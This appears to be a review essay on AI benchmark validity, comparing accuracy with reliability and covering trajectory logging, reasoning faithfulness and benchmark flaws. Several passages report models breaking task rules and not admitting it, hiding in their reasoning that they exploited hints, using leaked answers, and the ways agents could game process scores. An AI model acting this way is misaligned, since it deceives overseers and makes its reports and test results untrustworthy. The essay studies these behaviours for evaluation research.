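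The 10.7% figure depends on the researchers' cutoff score of 47. They chose it from a pilot experiment, in which a related score best separated passing runs from failing ones at about that level. The cutoff does not mark a point below which users find an agent's work less dependable. The researchers also classified 15 of the 122 lucky runs as following a valid but unusual route. Excluding those runs lowers the share to 9.4%.

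Among the "lucky" runs, the 41 incomplete fixes are closest to the problem of missing information. They passed because the tests didn't cover what they left out. Most of the other lucky runs were repetitive, unfocused or unchecked, and a user might never notice these flaws.

An orderly run can also rest on a guess. Suppose an agent reads the layout of the pit-stop database, writes a query with a guessed limit of 24 seconds, runs it and compares the result with the raw times. If the five reference runs had assumed 24 seconds too, the map would include that assumption as part of a known good route. The 30 DeepSWE solutions based on the same reading of the log window's undefined flag would have produced such a map. An agent can also reach a well-supported answer through a messy trajectory, for example by trying a dozen useless searches before it finds the file that defines "quick".

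### What a useful record holds

To separate a supported answer from a guess, a tester needs five kinds of information.

| What to record | Pit-stop example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What the system saw | The request, the column names and the ten times | A log of the prompt and of every file and tool result |
| What was missing | The limit for "quick", which could be anywhere from 22 to 30 seconds | The tester, who varies the missing value |
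| What the system assumed | Under 24 seconds | The number in its database query |
| What it checked | It searched the files for a definition, found none and asked nobody | A log of its tool calls and questions |
| Versions used | The model, harness, settings and copy of the database | Details saved with the run |

The query contains the number 24 even if the system never mentions the assumption in its reply. It would also show whether a system used 24.3 seconds and got the same count by a different rule. Other assumptions leave less evidence. If an agent deleted "the old branch", its log contains the branch's name but may not show whether the agent chose the branch for its age or because its name includes the word "old".

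Version details matter because an update can change which unstated requirements a model meets. Bronder kept the raw requests and responses, along with digital fingerprints of the model file and the software that ran it. The archive is still private, but another researcher with access could check the arithmetic by recomputing every score from the saved responses. To find out whether the model still behaves the same way, someone would have to run it again on new prompts.

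In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) shows how a program can score such a log without a language model as judge, so that the same log always gets the same score. For each question, the tester specifies what the agent must check and what it may use. An agent asked whether anyone wrote a review of an incident earns full marks for a correct "no" only if it searched the places where the review would be. An agent asked whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave loses marks for relying on a report dated 12 March.

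Flynt tried this with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company. He also ran the model without any documents, to see how well it could do from the questions alone.

| Type of question | Answer score, no documents | Answer score, with search | Trajectory score, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person could have known | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Whether one event caused another | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
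| Whether something happened | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |

On two of the three types, the model scored higher when it had seen nothing. Flynt attributes much of its success on the first two to patterns in the wording of the questions. Its score on the third is close to chance. A ranking by answer score alone would place the guesses above the searches. The searches didn't lead to good answers either, though, and a user would want neither version.

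A log of tool calls covers only what passes through the system's tools, so it won't include a document that a developer has already put into the prompt template. It can also show that an agent opened a document, but not that the agent used it. In one of Flynt's cases, the agent opened an incident ticket that listed a related discussion thread, never followed the link, and concluded that two connected events were unrelated. Its trajectory score was 0.637 and its answer score was 0.062.

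### Actions and stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can sometimes learn from it what a model assumed. In the case of Lucas and Emma, the mistake is visible in Qwen's reasoning. Qwen wrote that a "yes" for Emma would leave two qualifying candidates, then excluded her because nobody could confirm her value, although the prompt had ruled out treating unknown as false.

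A model's written reasoning is called faithful if it gives the factors that led to the answer, and often it does not. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain option. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of them, depending on the model. A 2025 study that Young set out to extend had found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

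These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates depend even more on which part of the response the tester reads. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. A record that keeps only the reply would lose most of the acknowledgements.

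Reasoning can also come after the decision it appears to explain. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. They compared the probes with a language model that read only the text written so far. On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the text-only model improved at about the same pace, which suggests DeepSeek-R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote.

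The researchers could cut up to 80% of the reasoning on the easier questions with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on the harder ones. This fits other findings, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Settling on 24 seconds as the limit for "quick" takes no calculation, so written reasoning probably explains that kind of decision badly. The text is more informative when it contains doubt or backtracking, which Boppana and colleagues found almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in the model's belief.

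Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer is not a reliable substitute for recording it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes security tests in which models broke the rules of a task. The models often wrote no reasoning about doing so and did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI relies on an automated review of the models' actions and reasoning, and people check the transcripts before it publishes results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

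A stated reason is still useful as a claim to test. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a method for doing this: change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a system explains that it used 24 seconds because a project file gives that limit. The tester can check the log to see whether the system opened the file. If it did, the tester can change the limit in the file. If the count stays at six, the stated reason was not the real one.

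### Who reads the records

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites figures of 100 million to a billion tokens of text per task for some agent tests. That is too much for anyone to read, so testers use language models to read it, and the models make mistakes.

Mohl and colleagues wrote prompts, which they call scanners, that tell a language model to look for four faults in a benchmark: answers left where the agent can find them, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear requirements for the answer. They compared the results with human labels using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. Scores ranged from 0.14, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 looking for broken tools, to 0.74, for GPT-5.4 looking for guessable tasks. GPT-5.4 caught only a quarter of the unclear requirements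 that people had confirmed. Counting those flagged by either model raised this to 61%. The real agreement may be lower, because the human graders could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test set.

The scanners nevertheless found relevant faults. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, doesn't always state how many digits an answer needs. One of its items rejects "light blue" because the reference answer is "blue". Some models passed without completing the task by guessing that a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, was "<0.05". One agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting chart, but it ran none of the programs and found the labels in the plotting code. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the developers' fix in the project's history.

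Varying the missing value works only for gaps that somebody has noticed, and this kind of search can help people notice them. It can also give some assurance when it finds nothing. Suppose 5% of runs contain a certain fault and a scanner catches half of those. Each run then has a 2.5% chance of being correctly flagged, so the chance of no correct flags in 120 runs is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. A clean result on 120 runs is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of runs have the fault. People who catch 80% of faults would need to read only about 75 runs for the same assurance. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, but several attempts at the same task are not.

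A judge's score depends heavily on what the judge is shown. In one of Flynt's cases, an agent denied that a page existed although it had never opened it. Two language models, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT 5.5, scored the agent's reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1 after seeing only the question and the reply, not the log or the right answer. The case shows that fluent prose can mislead a judge, but it doesn't show how these models would have scored the reply with the log. Ordinary accuracy marking would have caught this error because the answer was wrong.

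A better-organised log can help a judge spot unnecessary steps in an agent's work. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, give the judge an "evidence bank", a list of each action the agent took, the input it used and the result it got. On one set of test trajectories, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at this task from 86.1% to 94.6%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 55.7% to 70.5%. On a second set, Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had inserted the unnecessary steps themselves, and those an agent takes on its own may be harder to spot.

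### Valid detours and empty checks

Most tasks have several valid solutions, so a score based on the process can penalise a system for choosing an unusual one. Kim and colleagues took their tasks from a benchmark that supplies one correct route per request, and found that some requests had several. AgentLens merges five runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Sahoo and colleagues varied the reference runs on one task, the choice of runs accounted for 64% of the variation in scores, and the order of merging accounted for the rest.

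This objection is weaker against a test of whether the model had enough information to support its answer. Bronder's program checks only whether the information the model had seen still allowed another answer, regardless of the order or number of steps. GroundEval likewise specifies what an agent has to check but lets the agent choose how.

Agents can also game process scores, especially if developers use those scores in training. An agent could make its work look more orderly to AgentLens by running a test that checks nothing important, or satisfy GroundEval's search requirement by opening every listed document and ignoring the contents. Stated reasons are even easier to fake, since a model only has to write them. Young cites a 2025 experiment in which training led models to increasingly exploit hints, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

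A badly chosen process score can discourage checking. Kim and colleagues define efficiency as the share of the collected evidence that the final answer needs. A system that runs one query with an assumed limit and answers "six" scores 1. A more careful system that first searches the files for a definition, finds none and then runs the same query scores 1/2, because the count can be derived without the fruitless search. Training on this measure alone would teach a system to skip the search for a definition.

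A test that changes the hidden value between two versions of a task is harder to game. The prompt is the same in both versions, so a system that commits to a single answer can be right both times only if it obtains the missing value. The system could still learn to look up everything, whether or not the answer depends on it, so the test also needs control prompts that include all the necessary information, as a test of clarifying questions does.

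## The wider case against one accuracy score from a fixed test

Two large studies from 2026 suggest that accuracy scores would still have weaknesses if every prompt included all the information needed. One put AI agents through the same tasks repeatedly, with reworded instructions and failing tools. The other asked models very simple questions and measured how often they were right every time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

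In the first study, Rabanser and colleagues took their four-part division of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess how badly a system fails as well as how often. The failures in the last column are based on examples the researchers invented.

| Part of reliability | What the twelve measures compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and cost, across repeated runs | An agent approves a refund on three runs and refuses it on two |
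| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changes of data format and rewording | An agent understands "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM" |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success, in three different ways | An agent is right 55% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | An agent deletes shared documents where another only misfiles them |

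The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and on airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times. They also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the logs for broken rules. The researchers turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than they were in these tests.

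The formula for outcome consistency is short. If *p* is the share of runs on which an agent solves a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. The preprint mistakenly used a different formula, which gave zero to every task where the runs didn't all have the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as a coin toss. Several readers noticed the error, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same group's website, explains the correction.

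An agent that fails all five runs also gets a consistency score of 1. This is deliberate, because a company can give a person the tasks that an agent always fails, but it can't do that if the agent fails different tasks on different runs. A high consistency score is therefore no reason by itself to trust an agent. The least accurate agent in the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that solves 71.1%.

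Robustness to rewording is a ratio:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded instructions / accuracy on the original ones, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when the researchers reword its instructions scores 0.85 (68/80). Discrimination, one of the three measures of predictability, is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds scores 0.5.

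### How closely accuracy follows reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Among the newer models Princeton added, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. Agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

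The claim that accuracy rose "faster" than reliability is weaker than it seems, because the two scales differ. Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately, and even poor agents score well above zero on it. From the bottom of the tracker's table to the top, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. That is about 58 points for accuracy and 18 for reliability if both are put on a 100-point scale. The difference is much smaller as a share of the distance to a perfect score, where accuracy closes about 70% of the gap and reliability about 58%.

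The study does not give a correlation between accuracy and reliability, but anyone can calculate one from the 15 rows that Princeton publishes.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

The high correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and predictability counts against the view that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability, but part of it comes from how the tracker scores predictability. The tracker uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). An agent that always claims to be 100% sure scores 1 on each success and 0 on each failure, so its Brier score equals its accuracy. Since many of the agents are overconfident, their predictability scores rise with accuracy even if they are no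 better at recognizing their own limits. The correlations for consistency and robustness don't have this flaw, and they are much lower.

The overall correlation also depends on comparing very weak agents with very strong ones. Among the six agents with an accuracy above 65%, the ones a buyer would consider, the correlation falls to between 0.3 and 0.5. Six agents are too few for a firm figure, and rounding in the published scores adds to the uncertainty.

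Agents with the same accuracy can also have different weaknesses. Two agents in the tracker each solve about 50% of tasks. One keeps 96% of its accuracy when its instructions are reworded but has an outcome consistency of only 0.55. The other keeps 87% and has an outcome consistency of 0.67. A company whose customers phrase requests in many ways might prefer the first, and one that runs the same instruction every night might prefer the second.

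### Wrong answer keys, leaked answers and worn-out tests

Some apparent unreliability comes from flaws in the benchmark. τ-bench's developers had tried to remove all ambiguity, but a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their results on the other 26 tasks and compared them with results from the full set.

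Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for every agent and improved predictability and safety for almost all of them. The gain in predictability makes sense, because an agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which is some of the best evidence that ambiguous tasks are not the main reason agents vary from run to run. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of wrong answer keys.

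GAIA had the opposite problem, because its answers had leaked. Princeton found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many had gone straight to online copies of the benchmark. The group closed both routes. It also found and fixed a missing software component that had caused agents to fail every task with a spreadsheet, so errors in the test software had both raised and lowered scores. Leaked answers, like the published solutions that helped models pass SWE-bench Verified, raise accuracy without making an agent better at its work.

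Even a test without errors becomes less useful as systems improve. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the hardest level of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, once agents came close to full marks. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to reveal the test's flaws, but the logs of better agents revealed 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, which is one task fewer. The margin of error on 97.4% runs from about 87% to 99.5%, so the test can no longer separate the leading agents by accuracy. This matches the definition of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which is that a benchmark's top scores are statistically indistinguishable.

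Nadgir and colleagues still learned something about reliability from the worn-out test by running five agents five more times each and asking how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so users could not rely on it to decide which results to check.

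### Simple questions, asked many times

Agents' tasks are long and their software can fail in many ways, so it helps to look at a simpler case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools, and each prompt contained everything needed for the answer.

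The questions come in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout while keeping the same task. Every model answered each question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values for a family's four questions:

family pass^4 = pass^4(question 1) × pass^4(question 2) × pass^4(question 3) × pass^4(question 4)

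A single wrong response can lower this score sharply. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. Its accuracy on the family is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six responses to the fourth question, and five of them leave out the wrong response, so pass^4 for that question is 1/3. Pass^4 is 1 for each of the other three questions, so the family's score is 33%.

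The table shows the top five models and three others.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Sixteen tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
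| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average about 97% on one try and 86% when all sixteen responses must be right. Much of that drop is to be expected from a stricter rule. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get sixteen in a row only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better because their errors cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

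The strict family score widens the gaps between models but barely changes their order. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points on the family score, a difference that would matter to someone building an unattended service. But ranking all 18 models by family score instead of single-try accuracy swaps only two pairs of neighbours. A buyer who wanted only the most consistent model on these questions could have identified it from accuracy alone.

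The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Most of the models they then tested came out after the questions were written, so the selection did not target those models directly. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, slightly below the accuracy of the top 12 models on the whole set. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly or gave them the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. The family score also counts refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by more than four points.

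### How much of the problem is missing information

Missing information explains very little of the shortfall on these questions. Human testers first confirmed that 251 original questions were easy enough. Kelly and colleagues then discarded nearly half of the question families (115 of 251) for faults such as ambiguity, wrong answer keys and variants that changed the task. In the final set, a language model classified only 3% of the wrong responses as possibly correct or defensible, and 73% as errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

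A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong responses, resembles unsupported guesses. In these, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a detail that had changed, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. A model that does this will make assumptions when a prompt leaves something out, and sometimes even when the prompt rules them out. Completing the prompt therefore doesn't prevent all bad assumptions.

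No study separates the failures caused by missing information from those with other causes. The shares would vary between groups of users, since some people leave out more than others. But the two problems affect scores differently. When prompts are complete, accuracy overstates how much users can depend on a system but often ranks systems in roughly the right order. The ranking can change when information is missing, as in AM-Bench, where the model that came last on complete tasks came first when the goal was missing. This contrast is based on few comparisons.

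The remedies also differ. A benchmark author can expose erratic behaviour by repeating and rewording a complete task, without writing new answers. These methods don't reveal when a model makes the same guess each time about a value missing from the prompt, so a developer could raise every score in the Princeton study without correcting that behaviour.

### What benchmark authors report about validity

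These weaknesses matter more because many authors don't routinely check what their scores mean, according to a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. For the review, 29 experts read papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its items and supported its claims.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
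| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 16.0% figure matters most for rankings. Without a margin of error, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better system or luck on a few items. The 53.4% figure is harder to interpret because it counts papers that presented any evidence of validity, however weak. A paper could qualify by explaining that its tasks came from real programming work, which is relevant but doesn't show that systems with high scores do well in a real job.

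The choice of items can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that takes its questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. For the same reason, a test made up of complete prompts is weak evidence of how well a model performs for users who write incomplete ones.

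The review describes reporting habits, so a benchmark published without evidence of validity may still be valid. Its categories also involved judgement, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The newest papers date from 2024, so the figures don't cover the 2026 benchmarks that test clarifying questions or record trajectories.

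### Estimating the ability behind the scores

Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires and intelligence tests, and they responded with statistics. If many imperfect tests measure the same ability, their results should rise and fall together, and a researcher can use the shared pattern to estimate the ability itself. This is a latent factor model. In its simplest form, the score of system *i* on benchmark *j* is

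score = (loading of benchmark j) × (ability of system i) + error

The loading describes how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. The error covers everything specific to that benchmark, such as wrong answer keys or leaked items. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme versions. In one, each benchmark measures its own separate ability, an assumption implicit in many leaderboards. In the other, a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common.

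Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the general ability found in this way often stands in for model size. Language models get better at most things as developers add parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so a factor that explains most of the scores may measure little besides size. Another method, based on the laws that relate size to performance, accounts for size but not for errors in the benchmarks.

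In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, a system's size helps determine several underlying capabilities, which in turn determine its scores, with some error. Kearns fitted the model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It described the data better than an ordinary factor model, by measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor linked to size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the method based on size and performance.

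This improves on treating each score as a direct reading of an ability, because it lets researchers test whether two "reasoning" benchmarks measure the same thing. It can't settle whether accuracy is a valid measure of reliability, because the model uses only benchmark scores. If all the benchmarks give credit for lucky matches, a system that guesses what authors usually mean will score higher on all of them. The model would then count that habit as part of a capability, since it counts only what the benchmarks don't share as error. To find out whether the capability predicts reliability, researchers would need a different kind of measurement, such as results from users whose hidden values differ.

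### The defence of accuracy

The simplest argument for accuracy is that it is easy to measure. A program can mark thousands of answers in seconds, and another laboratory can repeat the test and get nearly the same result. Measuring reliability takes far more work. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the Princeton study, reports that assessing 14 models took 500 runs of the two benchmarks. One run per model on each would have taken 28. A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model during training may find a rough measure available every day more useful than a good one available once a month.

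Accuracy scores are comparable only if the test conditions match. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of tasks with one harness and 51.3% with another. If the second result were compared with a rival model's score from a better harness, the gap would reflect the software as much as the models.

A stronger argument is that different tests tend to agree. Several studies in 2026 measured this.

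- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 models on five well-known tests.
- With 156 models and ten tests, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75%.
- *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) pooled the scores of 118 models on 114 benchmarks and needed eight factors to explain 90% of the variation. It proposes running a new model on a few well-chosen benchmarks and predicting the rest.
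- *Benchmark^2* (2026) compared rankings within a field. Two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and a set of competition problems, had a rank correlation of 0.88, which means that they put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order.

This agreement counters the complaint that a score reflects only the quirks of one test. If wrong answer keys and odd wording dominated the results, rankings would differ much more between benchmarks. But the benchmarks could still share faults, and the second of these studies treats the agreement partly as a weakness because many benchmarks measure the same thing. If Kearns is right, some of the agreement also comes from mixing models of very different sizes. Large models beat small ones on almost any test, while a buyer usually has to choose between models that are close.

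Accuracy is also somewhat related to consistency. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) scored 1,140 runs of agents that call tools. Where agents chose nearly the same tools on every run, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% where their choices varied more. Differences in details such as the wording of a search had no clear effect. In their small sample, Nadgir and colleagues likewise found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. These results are evidence against the claim that accuracy and reliability are entirely unrelated, but the correlation between consistent tool choice and correctness was only 0.32, which allows for many exceptions.

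Some defenders even expect reliability problems to disappear as accuracy approaches 100%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that developers keep moving to harder tasks as the old ones become easy. They estimate that an agent working alone where mistakes are serious would need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that language models are on course to reach this, but concede that they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising at its recent linear rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

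The argument also assumes that the test prompts resemble real users' requests. A system could score 100% on complete prompts and still fail users who leave things out, because the test never required it to notice missing information. Near-perfect accuracy would imply reliability only if the test included incomplete requests about as often as real users make them, and if the missing details varied as they do among those users.

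The defence is strongest when accuracy is low. The chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts, pass^k, is never higher than its accuracy on a single attempt. If a system solves only 40% of tasks when the prompt states everything, getting missing facts through clarifying questions will not usually make it dependable. A poor score on fully specified tasks is therefore good evidence that a system is not ready to do those tasks alone.

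A system that correctly declines the tasks it can't solve might still suit an office where people can take over those tasks, although declining earns no credit under plain accuracy.
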